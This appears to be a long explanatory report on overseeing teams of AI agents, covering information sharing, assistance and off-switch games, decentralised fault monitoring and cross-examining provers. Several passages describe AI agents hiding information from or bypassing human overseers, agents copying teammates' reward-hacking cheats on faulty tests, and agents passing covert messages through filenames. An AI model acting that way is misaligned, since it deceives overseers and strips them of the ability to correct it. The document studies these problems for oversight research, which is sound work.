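HiddenBench gives each agent its facts in a few short sentences. TeamGym, the October 2026 test in which Park and colleagues compared teams with a single fully informed model, also requires agents to find the facts in real documents. The documents come from 12 collections and include contracts and company filings.

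For each decision, Park and colleagues looked for pieces of evidence that support the correct answer, such as a sentence, a table or a block of code. They checked that the pieces together are enough to reach the answer, then removed them one at a time to see whether the answer became uncertain. The pieces that passed are the pivotal facts. Finally, they kept only the problems that GPT-5.5 solved at least once when given all the pivotal facts, which left 341 for the main evaluation.

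The eight models then faced each problem in three conditions:

| Condition | What the agents receive | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | All the pivotal facts | |
| Team with facts | One pivotal fact each | 22.9 points lower than one agent |
| Team with documents | Source material containing the same facts | A further 19.9 points lower |

In one tax problem, for example, a pivotal fact is that a man named George received $5,012. In the second condition, an agent receives this fact directly. In the third, it gets a longer excerpt and has to notice the payment and recognise that it matters.

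Part of the 19.9-point loss may come from the difficulty of reading rather than from teamwork, since a single model would probably also miss some facts in long documents. But an overseer who divides a job among agents usually gives them documents, not ready-made facts, so the combined loss of almost 43 points is closer to what the overseer would face.

### Who speaks, and what they are asked

Park and colleagues compared five ways of organising the discussion. In three, agents spoke in a fixed order, chose the next speaker themselves or all responded at once. In the other two, a coordinator questioned one agent at a time or sent everyone the same question. No arrangement was best in every case, because the results depended on how the facts were divided and on which model made the final decision.

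When agents speak in turn, later speakers can combine earlier facts, but they can also repeat earlier mistakes. With Qwen3 models in every role, taking turns worked better than responding all at once. When GPT-5.5 replaced only the final decision maker, responding all at once worked best. Park and colleagues also edited the transcripts and reran the final decision. Adding correct combinations of facts raised the success rate by 6 to 18 points, while removing repeated errors raised it by at most 8 points.

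Narrow questions caused some of the losses. On financial problems where each agent had one fact, agents scored 17.8 points higher when they spoke in a fixed order than when a coordinator questioned them. The gap grew to 31.4 points when one agent had all but one of the facts. Almost all the needed agents spoke, but the coordinator often asked the well-informed agent about only part of what it knew. Much of the additional loss disappeared when the question also listed the topics of that agent's facts and asked for evidence on each. An overseer therefore cannot conclude that the important facts came out just because the log includes a message from every agent.

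More messages can also make a decision worse. In a set of 44 tax problems, some agents had no pivotal fact. When these agents received documents anyway and all the agents responded at once, the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. Park and colleagues then deleted those agents' messages and reran only the final decision, which raised the success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%. The relevant evidence was already in the transcript, but the final decision maker had not used it properly.

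Very short messages also hurt performance. On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens per message increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. Together with the tax results, this suggests that an overseer should let agents write enough to report their evidence but be selective about which agents contribute.

### Training agents as a team

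Park and colleagues also trained small Qwen2.5 models, rewarding them for the quality of the team's final decision, as judged by GPT-5.5. They did not separately reward agents for speaking or sharing facts.

| Problems | Organisation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, used to select the model | Coordinator | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Merger agreements, new to the model | Coordinator | 5.1% | 5.6% |
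| Claims about company filings, used to select the model | Agents choose the next speaker | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Long financial documents, new four-agent teams | Agents choose the next speaker | 25.5% | 40.8% |

In teams with a coordinator, training led the coordinator to ask short questions and to ask every agent. It still asked every agent when working on merger agreements, but the decisions there hardly improved. In teams without a coordinator, the gains from training on financial documents did extend to new problems with a team size not included in that training.

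In that second arrangement, most of the improvement came from better discussions. When Park and colleagues kept the final decision maker fixed and replaced the original discussions with those of the trained team, scores rose by about 7 points. Replacing only the final decision maker with its trained version did not raise scores significantly.

More agents spoke after training, but their discussions did not always include more of the pivotal facts. On claims about company filings, the share of these facts that appeared in the discussion rose from 38% to 54%. On the new financial problems, it stayed at 63%, even though the share of teams in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

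## An overseer who sees less than the agents

Like the agents, an overseer makes decisions during a run, such as whether to stop a deployment, and may have private information. The engineer at the shop knows how many failed payments are acceptable in exchange for a faster repair, which the agents can only guess. Theorists therefore model the overseer as one more decision maker, who knows the objective best but sees little of the code, the logs or the servers.

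### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an AI share the human's objective, but only the human knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from what she does. In the basic version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both players see everything else about the situation.

If the human wants either speed or caution and the AI has no private information, she can always work out how likely the AI considers each objective. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, notes that these probabilities are all the players need to remember about her objective. An imagined planner, called a fictitious coordinator, can therefore plan for both players using only what they both know. At each step it picks an action for the AI, an action for a human who wants speed, and an action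 for one who wants caution. If the human can approve, reject or delay a deployment, there are nine possible pairs of instructions for her, with one instruction in each pair for each objective. If she then rejects a deployment that only a cautious person would reject, the probability that she wants caution rises to 1. The planner faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the only hidden part of the state is the human's objective.

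This method fails when the AI has private observations too, because the human can no longer work out what the AI believes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this version. This version is a two-member Dec-POMDP, so finding the best pair of rules for the human and the AI is NEXP-hard in general.

### When an AI should shorten a list

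Emmons and colleagues asked whether an AI that fully shares a human's objective would ever reduce what the human sees. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second from the first, for example by deleting entries or adding random noise, but could not produce the first from the second.

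An AI without private information never needs to interfere. Suppose it installs some software, which succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. If the AI leaves error logging off, the human should skip the experiment and get 0. If the AI turns logging on, she can run the experiment only after a success and get 0.5 on average, so the best policy is to turn logging on, which reveals the AI's failures.

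In another example, the human wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Of the ten versions, only some are available and only some work with her other software. Her screen lists the available versions. The AI sees which versions are compatible but cannot send her a message. It can only remove entries from her list. The team gets a reward of 1 if she installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

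If the AI leaves the list alone, she has to guess. When all combinations with at least one working version are equally likely, her choice works about 53% of the time. If the AI removes every incompatible version, she can pick any remaining entry and the team always earns 1. Each removal is observation-interfering, because the AI could have left the entry in place without penalty. But every optimal pair of rules includes such removals, and the human can choose well without knowing about them.

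### Why this does not contradict the value of information

According to a classic theorem, extra information never hurts a single decision maker who uses it optimally, because she can ignore it. The CUDA example seems to contradict this, since the human does better with a shorter list.

However, the AI uses its private information to decide which entries to remove. Each removal on its own takes information away, but a human who knows the AI's rule can infer from the short list which versions are compatible, and the full list does not show this.

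Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of rules in which the AI's rule as a whole does not interfere with what the human observes. The proof picks an optimal pair that leaves the human least uncertain on average. If another AI rule had the same effects on the world but gave her more information, the AI could switch to it and the team would lose nothing, because she could blur the extra information and act as before. The new pair would also be optimal but would leave her less uncertain, so no such rule can exist.

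Even if the AI hides things, a human who knows its rule can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this hiding interference rather than deception. But an overseer who does not know the rule cannot tell from a short list whether the AI removed entries because they were incompatible or for some other reason.

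### Hiding information to learn preferences or prevent mistakes

An AI may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose she picks one of two computers for a job today, and the AI will pick one for her later. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. The right choice is worth 1 today and 10 later. Both of today's computers have ordinary processors, but the brands differ.

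If the AI describes the computers truthfully, she picks her favourite brand and earns 1. The AI learns nothing about her stronger preference, so its later choice is right half the time and adds 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the AI makes one computer look like a graphics computer, her choice reveals her stronger preference. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the AI's later choice is always right and adds 10, for a total of 10.5.

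Here the AI's rule as a whole interferes, and a human who takes the description at face value believes something false. The human and the AI could earn the same 10.5 without interference if she used a code, such as picking the first computer whenever she prefers graphics chips, but Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. If both sides can send messages freely, the AI doesn't need to interfere.

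The third incentive comes from human error. Suppose one setting of a command is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error in which people choose correctly more often when more is at stake. At one level of error, a human who has read the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7. If she has read only the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and picks correctly 98% of the time. Her average payoff is slightly higher with the summary (3.93) than with the manual (3.86), but the manual is better if her choices are random enough.

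### Letting the human press the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies the similar question of when an AI should let a human stop it. An AI considering an action can take it at once, wait for the human's approval or switch itself off. Suppose the AI believes the action is equally likely to be worth +3 or −5, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 1.5 on average because the human approves the action only if it is good, so the AI has no reason to bypass her.

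*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes one assumption, so that the human no longer knows everything the AI knows. In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code written for one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

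| Human's system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to judge by her version alone. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the optimal pair of rules, the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks the human only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Asking about legacy code would lower the payoff, because she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails.

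If the AI could add the word "legacy" or "modern" to its question, it could always wait. The human would then decide correctly in all four cases, and the expected payoff would be 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, and that it never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to its own. Both results hold even if neither player sees the full state. When each knows something the other doesn't, whether to wait depends on the payoffs, and deciding whether some pair of rules reaches a given payoff is NP-complete.

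### Why a better-informed human may be asked less often

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, X and Y. Again, only the AI can see the type.

| Human's system | Code X | Code Y |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

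At first the human sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she refuses, but if she has version 2.0, she approves. The AI's best choice is to wait whichever type of code it has, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Suppose she sees the full version number. She refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. If the AI still always waited, the payoff would be (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.17, but she would block code X on version 1.0, where it is worth +1. In the optimal pair of rules, the AI runs X without asking and waits only with Y, which raises the payoff to 8/6, or about 1.33.

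When the overseer can see the full number, the team can run the code in every case except the one worth −5, but only if the AI stops asking about X. If she insists on approving every run, seeing the full number still helps, but the team gets a sixth of a point less than it could.

Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. In another of their examples, an AI that fixes bugs can tell whether a program has few, some or many, and asks first unless there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. A message channel too narrow to carry everything the AI sees can also make it defer less, even though a wide enough channel would let it always defer.

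Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the AI's question implies about its observations. Giving her more information can then lower the team's payoff, in one example from 1/2 to 1/3. With less information, she approves a group of cases that is good on average, and the AI switches itself off in the bad ones. She refuses some of those cases herself, including a good one, when she can tell them apart better. An AI that shares her objective would therefore have a reason to give her less information.

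### Questions that the human treats as routine

Garber and colleagues' model has no penalty for asking. Tong adds one and shows that the AI may then stay silent about a danger it knows of. For example, a coding agent proposes a change to a company's login system and finds a hidden fault that the change would expose. The change is worth +430 if there is no fault and −840 if there is one. The manager, who cannot read the code, puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so she calculates the change's expected value as 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

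If she treats the agent's question as routine, she will approve the change anyway. Asking would then lose the team 100 and make no difference, so the agent goes ahead without asking and the team loses 840. If they both understand that the agent asks only when it has found a fault, she takes the question as a warning and stops the change, and the team loses only the 100.

Tong recommends making questions credible, for instance by keeping them rare enough to be informative. Requiring agents to ask before every step would make their questions less credible, unless each one explained what the agent had found. Over repeated rounds, the manager may learn from bad outcomes that the agent's changes are risky. The agent can also ask even when she will approve, so that she takes its next question seriously.

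### Assumptions and remedies

In all these examples, the AI hides information or bypasses the human because this raises a payoff they share. An AI with different goals might do the same for its own benefit. Garber and colleagues warn that even a shared payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about, in which case bypassing her could be harmful. Their analysis assumes a single round, and its main results also assume a rational human. Most of the results concern optimal rules, and an AI that has not found them may behave differently.

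*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) shows that when an AI gains by acting alone more often, the human is no worse off, provided that both players' incentives follow one common function and asking the human is burdensome for the AI. This guarantee does not cover an AI with private observations, because both players see the full state in the model.

The most direct remedy is for the AI to tell the human what it sees. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI can send the human everything it sees, some optimal pair of rules includes no interfering actions. They caution that reading messages takes the human time and effort, and that she may not understand them. They also suggest that an AI could tell the user when it hides something and let them undo it. In the CUDA example, the AI could mark the incompatible versions instead of removing them.

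Another remedy is to give the AI objectives besides the shared payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, a small set of such objectives guarantees that the AI remains corrigible, meaning that it lets humans correct it or switch it off. This kind of guarantee can lower the payoff. In the file-deletion example, forbidding the AI to bypass the human reduces the best expected payoff from 1.75 to 1.25. The team then does best if the AI switches itself off when it sees legacy code and asks the human when it sees modern code.

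### From one AI to a team

Emmons and colleagues consider only one human and one AI, and leave larger groups to future work. Their examples of interference still apply to teams, because adding agents that do nothing leaves the payoffs unchanged. The reassuring results are harder to extend. If the agents pool everything they see and act as one, the human can treat them as a single AI. Otherwise, she has to know the whole joint policy to interpret what she sees.

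Agents with the same goal may also disagree about whether to ask a human. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) study two AI agents that can each act or let a human decide for them. They point out that agents that share the human's objective can still conflict if they have different beliefs about what it is. They call the system corrigible only if the sole stable outcome is for both agents to ask. Whether it is depends on the agents' beliefs about the payoffs and about how rational the human is. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent may even become more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational.

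A team can also fail without any agent having a reason to ask. Tong's coding agent knows that its change is harmful, so a credible question would prevent the damage. In the shop, no single agent knew that deploying would cause harm, so none would have asked the engineer that night, even if all three had always asked when they saw a danger and the engineer had taken every question seriously.

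## Checking a team from separate records

If the agents don't report a problem themselves, the overseer has to check the team from outside. How much work this takes depends on what the overseer wants to know: how good the team's rules are, whether better ones exist, or whether something has gone wrong in the current run.

### Four checks and their costs

| Check | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|
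| How well does a given joint policy do? | Polynomial in the number of combinations of states and memory settings |
| Could one agent do better if the others kept their rules? | PSPACE-complete |
| Could the team do better if all the rules could change? | NEXP-complete |
| Will a fault during a run come to light? | From polynomial to undecidable, depending on who sees and reports what |

Suppose the engineer has a complete model of the shop and knows all three agents' rules. If each agent acts on its latest observation and a small memory, a computer can calculate the expected reward by updating the probability of every combination of state and memory settings at each step. Dec-Tiger has two states, so two agents with two memory settings each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Ten such agents would give 1,024 combinations for every state, so the work grows quickly with the number of agents,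 though only in proportion to the number of steps.

Without a model, the engineer can test the team by running it repeatedly. If 299 independent trial runs all succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs fail. This holds for any number of agents and however complicated their rules are, but only if the trial runs resemble the real ones.

Finding out whether the rules could be better is harder. Checking the agents one at a time requires solving a single-agent planning problem for each, and shows only that the team is person-by-person optimal. Checking the whole team at once is the NEXP-complete problem from the tiling proof.

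Even the best rules sometimes lead to a bad run, so the engineer couldn't use any of these answers to tell whether last night's deployment went wrong. The engineer can detect a fault without searching for better rules, but only if the records of faulty runs differ from those of normal ones.

### Faults that some monitor always notices

Engineers often model fault detection with discrete-event systems, which move between a finite number of states through events. Only some events appear in a log. The fault itself never does, so a monitor has to infer it from the events it sees. According to *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010), a polynomial-time test can determine whether a single monitor will always detect a fault within a fixed number of steps.

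With several monitors, it matters whether they can report to anyone. Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis (2000), in *Coordinated decentralized protocols for failure diagnosis of discrete event systems*, presented three protocols, including one in which the monitors communicate neither with each other nor with a coordinator. Qiu and Kumar (2006), in *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems*, formalised what such monitors can achieve as codiagnosability. In Cassez's version, a system is codiagnosable if there are a number of steps Δ and a rule for each monitor such that

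1. no monitor raises an alarm in a run without a fault, and
2. at least one monitor raises an alarm in every run that continues for Δ steps or more after a fault.

Suppose the only possible fault in the shop is that C deploys before the database conversion finishes. The checkout then rejects every newer card, which it never does otherwise, and at least one in any ten customers has a newer card. A monitor that reads the checkout's error log will detect the fault within ten payments. The system is therefore codiagnosable, even if the monitors for the code and the database never detect anything.

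A system is not codiagnosable if, however large Δ is, some faulty run of that length looks to each monitor like a run without a fault. The fault-free run can be different for each monitor. To test for this, a computer searches for the faulty run and its lookalikes at once, using one copy of the system for the faulty run and one for each monitor. For a system with 100 states, this means searching 100³, or a million, combinations of states with two monitors, and 100¹¹, or 10²², with ten.

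For a fixed number of monitors, the test takes time polynomial in the size of the system, which is the sense in which Qiu and Kumar called their method polynomial. Cassez proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of monitors can grow. Researchers have sometimes overlooked this difference. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (Zhang, 2026) corrects a 2011 paper whose title includes "polynomial time verification" but whose algorithm takes exponential time. If the system can stop altogether or continue forever without a log entry, that algorithm can also wrongly report that a fault would go unnoticed. AI agents can do both, by hanging or by repeating a step that nothing records.

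Running the monitors takes much less computation than checking in advance that at least one of them will always detect a fault. A monitor can keep a list of the states that fit its observations so far and update it after each event. With 100 states, the list never has more than 100 entries, or 200 if each entry also records whether a fault has occurred.

Detecting faults is also different from confirming that there were none. For a single monitor, the two guarantees are equivalent, but *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, points out that with several monitors neither implies the other. Suppose one kind of fault leaves signs only in the code log and another kind only in the server log. Each fault is then detected by at least one monitor. But in a run without faults, the monitor of the code log cannot rule out a server fault, and the monitor of the server log cannot rule out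 a code fault. The engineer can infer that there were no faults only if both monitors are still working and neither reports one.

### What pooled logs can and cannot show

An overseer who collects all the logs can catch faults that no monitor would catch from one log alone. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, give an example that fits a shop's refunds. In a normal run, requests and refunds alternate. A faulty run does the same but ends with extra refunds. One log records only requests and the other only refunds. After one request and two refunds, the request log matches a normal run with one request, and the refund log matches a normal run with two refunds. Anyone who compares the two logs can see the extra refund.

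However, pooling does not recover the order of events in different logs. For example, deploying B's code is safe only if the database conversion has already ended. The database log records only the end of the conversion, and the deployment log records only the deployment, so the two logs together don't show whether the deployment was safe.

| Run | Database log | Deployment log |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b: safe | a | b |
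| b, then a: unsafe | a | b |

Each log is the same in both runs, so the engineer could not tell the runs apart even with complete copies of both and unlimited computing power. Timestamps would help only if the clocks agreed closely enough. Suppose C deploys at 12:00, the conversion ends at 12:01 and the database's clock is two minutes slow. The database then logs the conversion as ending at 11:59, and the deployment looks safe.

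Tripakis (2004) uses this two-event example in *Distributed Observation Problems* to illustrate a general property now called joint observability. A system is jointly observable if someone with all the logs can always tell whether a run was safe. Equivalently, no safe run leaves the same entries as an unsafe run in every log.

It is easy to see that the property fails in the example, but Tripakis proved that no algorithm can determine for every finite-state system whether it holds, even with only two logs. By contrast, Tripakis and Rudie show that an algorithm can always determine whether, in every run, at least one monitor can tell on its own if the run was safe. Pooling the logs never gives less information than reading them separately, but it is harder to establish in advance that the pooled logs will be enough.

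The difference arises because a computer can look for a different lookalike for each monitor when the monitors work separately. With pooled logs, it has to find one run that matches another in every log at once, and the two runs may make their entries in very different orders. One run might make a thousand entries in the first log before it makes any in the second, while the other alternates between them. To compare the runs event by event, the computer has to remember the entries that one run has made and the other has not, and the number of these entries can grow without limit.

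Tripakis first proved the result in 2001 using Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about tiles with one word on the top and another on the bottom. The goal is to line up tiles, using each as often as needed, so that both rows spell the same text. For example, if tile 1 has x on top and xy below, and tile 2 has yx on top and x below, placing tile 1 before tile 2 spells xyx in both rows. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

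Suppose a system picks a sequence of tiles and writes their numbers in one log. In the other log, it writes the tiles' top words if the run is safe and their bottom words if the run is unsafe. A safe run and an unsafe run can then leave identical logs exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm for checking joint observability would therefore also solve every such puzzle.

The difficulty remains even when monitors send much less than logs of unlimited length. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) considers two monitors that each send a single bit to a centre, which raises an alarm if the bits differ. No algorithm can decide for every system whether the monitors have rules that make this alarm correct. An algorithm can decide this if the centre instead raises an alarm whenever either bit is 1, or only when both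 are. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of monitors. An overseer therefore has a reason to prefer alarms that any monitor can trigger alone, because an algorithm can check in advance whether they will work.

*Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) extends the undecidability result from observing a system to controlling it. No algorithm can always tell whether separate controllers could keep a system within its rules when a centre may combine their decisions in any way.

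### Cases that an algorithm can decide

These results are for finite-state systems in general, and the problem is easier for some important kinds. Tripakis found that joint observability is decidable if neighbouring events that share no log can always occur in either order, as when separate components run independently. In such systems, the pooled logs are enough if someone who saw all the logged events in order could tell safe runs from unsafe ones, and if swapping neighbouring events from different logs never makes a safe run unsafe. The shop fails the second condition, because safety depends on whether the conversion or the deployment came first.

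Limiting the length of a run also makes the problem decidable, because a computer can then compare all the possible runs. There may be very many, since ten possible events allow up to 10²⁰ sequences of 20 events. Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2017), in *Decentralized Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Synchronizations*, study a coordinator that collects new log entries at intervals, with a limited number of events between collections. If every event appears in at least one log and the coordinator collects after each event, it can always tell whether the run is still safe. At the shop, collecting the logs after the first of the two events would show which came first.

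Collecting records so often may be burdensome, so Giua and colleagues also give a procedure for determining when the coordinator needs to collect them. But they assume that the coordinator always knows how many events have occurred, which is realistic when events follow a fixed schedule. Language-model agents can take seconds or hours to complete a step, so their overseer would need some other way to count events.

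### Agents that pass alone and fail together

Testing each agent individually before the team starts work can miss faults, because the test covers only the observations the agent receives when it works alone. In a team, the agent also sees what the other agents have done, and its rule may then produce very different behavior.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how large this difference can be. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly submit correct code or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer.

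Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Some problems may lead to more cheating than others, so this comparison alone does not prove that agents copied each other. But the same pattern appeared when Vaid planted the records. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% when the record contained no accepted cheat to 86% when it contained one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents shown the same cheat, adding one line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance lowered the share from 96% to 68%.

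Some agents cheated without a planted example. In the teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

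Even a low rate of cheating matters in a large team. If each of 16 agents independently cheats 7% of the time, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round is 69%. An overseer who had tested the agents separately would expect about one bad submission per round, but once a faulty check accepts that submission, most of the other agents may cheat too.

Even a better check may not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated. Although the reviewer had judged almost every submission correctly, the other agents could still see in the record how to pass the test.

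Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate at that later point was 12%.

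An honest agent's warning worked much less well when the team's record labelled a cheat as accepted. After the warning, 82% of agents in these teams cheated, compared with 20% in teams whose record contained a cheat without a label.

It is less clear how far the habit carries over to new work. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

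Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates in ordinary work may be quite different. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Testing each agent alone would not reveal such differences, so an overseer would need to include teammates' bad work in the test inputs.

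### Cross-examining two provers

Keeping agents apart stops them from copying each other's work, and it can also give a weak overseer much more power to check their claims. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a verifier with only polynomial time can check any claim in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot talk to each other. Theorists write this as MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs.

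The provers may have unlimited computing power, and the verifier does not trust them. If a claim of n bits is true, honest provers can convince the verifier with probability above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. If it is false, no pair of provers can convince the verifier with probability above 2⁻ⁿ. A single prover can convince such a verifier only of claims in PSPACE, and adding provers beyond two does not expand the set of claims that can be proved.

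In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser compare the provers to two people suspected of robbing a bank together. If the suspects are innocent, they can convince the police of it more easily when questioned in separate rooms, because each can then corroborate the other's story without having heard it.

For example, the provers might claim that some joint policy earns a team at least a certain reward. Written out as a table, the policy may be exponentially long, so the verifier can look at only a few entries of any proof. If it asked a single prover for those entries, the prover could adapt each answer to the earlier questions and never commit itself to one table. The second prover prevents this:

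1. The verifier asks prover 1 for all the entries it needs, say 100.
2. It picks one of these 100 questions at random and puts it to prover 2.
3. It rejects the claim if the two answers differ or if prover 1's answers fail the verifier's test.

Prover 2 hears only one question, so it cannot adapt its answer to the others, and its possible answers form a fixed table. If the claim is false, almost any selection of entries from such a table will fail the test. To pass, prover 1 has to give at least one answer that differs from prover 2's table, and the verifier will recheck that answer with a probability of at least 1%. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that the provers have never been caught is about 1 in 23,000.

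But a table with a single wrong entry would pass almost every spot check. To catch such errors, Babai and colleagues have the provers extend the table using polynomials of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than 10 points. If the verifier compares them at one of a million points, chosen at random, it will notice the difference at least 99.999% of the time. A single error in the original table therefore changes most entries in the extended one.

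The same idea lets the verifier check a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ entries in 100 rounds. In each round, the prover states a polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous total, replaces the variable with a random number and uses the resulting value as the next total. A prover who starts with a false total almost certainly has to state a false polynomial in every round. At the end, the verifier needs only one value from the extended table to detect the false total.

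The separation between agents that makes a team's best policy hard to compute also makes it easier to check a claim that a good enough policy exists. The same would be true of a claim that no such policy exists only if claims of that kind also belonged to NEXP, which nobody has proved.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to deployed agents

The two provers must not communicate during a round. Babai and colleagues rule out even signals sent through the timing of messages. But deployed agents often share files and code, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face passed messages through filenames. The verifier must also keep its random choices private, because provers who could predict the questions could prepare matching answers.

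The theorem still holds if the provers are copies of one model. It already allows them to agree on a strategy beforehand, and even to talk between rounds, so identical habits give them no further advantage.

Private observations are a more serious obstacle. Both provers know the whole claim and can work out the same table, so honest provers always agree. But in the shop, an honest A would report that only cards saved before March were failing, while an honest B would not know the date, so a disagreement between them would not show that either was lying.

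The provers also have to do more computation than any AI agent could manage for large problems. Honest provers need only exponential time to prove a claim that an algorithm can settle in exponential time. For other claims in NEXP, they first have to find the exponentially long table, which Fortnow and colleagues note may take even more computing power.

Finally, the claim has to be a precise mathematical statement that follows from information the provers have. "This repair is safe" meets this standard only if someone has defined the code, the database and safety exactly. Cross-examination also can't recover a fact that nobody recorded. If one agent has only the database log and another has only the deployment log, the engineer won't learn which event came first, even if both agents answer every question honestly.

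## When the responsible agent cannot be identified

An overseer who knows that a run failed may still be unable to tell which agent caused the failure. The records may be poor, and errors by different agents can leave exactly the same evidence.

### Two agents and one wrong answer

Suppose two agents each see a private bit (0 or 1) and report it. A program combines the reports by exclusive-or, so the team's answer is 1 if the reports differ and 0 if they match. The overseer learns only whether the answer is right.

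| Agent 1's report | Agent 2's report | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right |

If one agent misreports, the answer is wrong whichever agent it was. If both do, their errors cancel and the overseer sees a success.

More runs don't help identify the responsible agent. If each agent independently misreports 10% of the time, the answer is wrong in 18% of runs. The same is true if either agent misreports 18% of the time and the other never does. After a million runs, the overseer would know the failure rate very precisely, but not whether to replace agent 1, agent 2 or both.

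A log of the reports doesn't identify the responsible agent either. Suppose agent 1 reported 0 and agent 2 reported 1, so the team answered 1, but the right answer was 0. Either both bits were 0 and agent 2 misreported, or both were 1 and agent 1 did. If the two cases are equally common, each agent is equally likely to have misreported.

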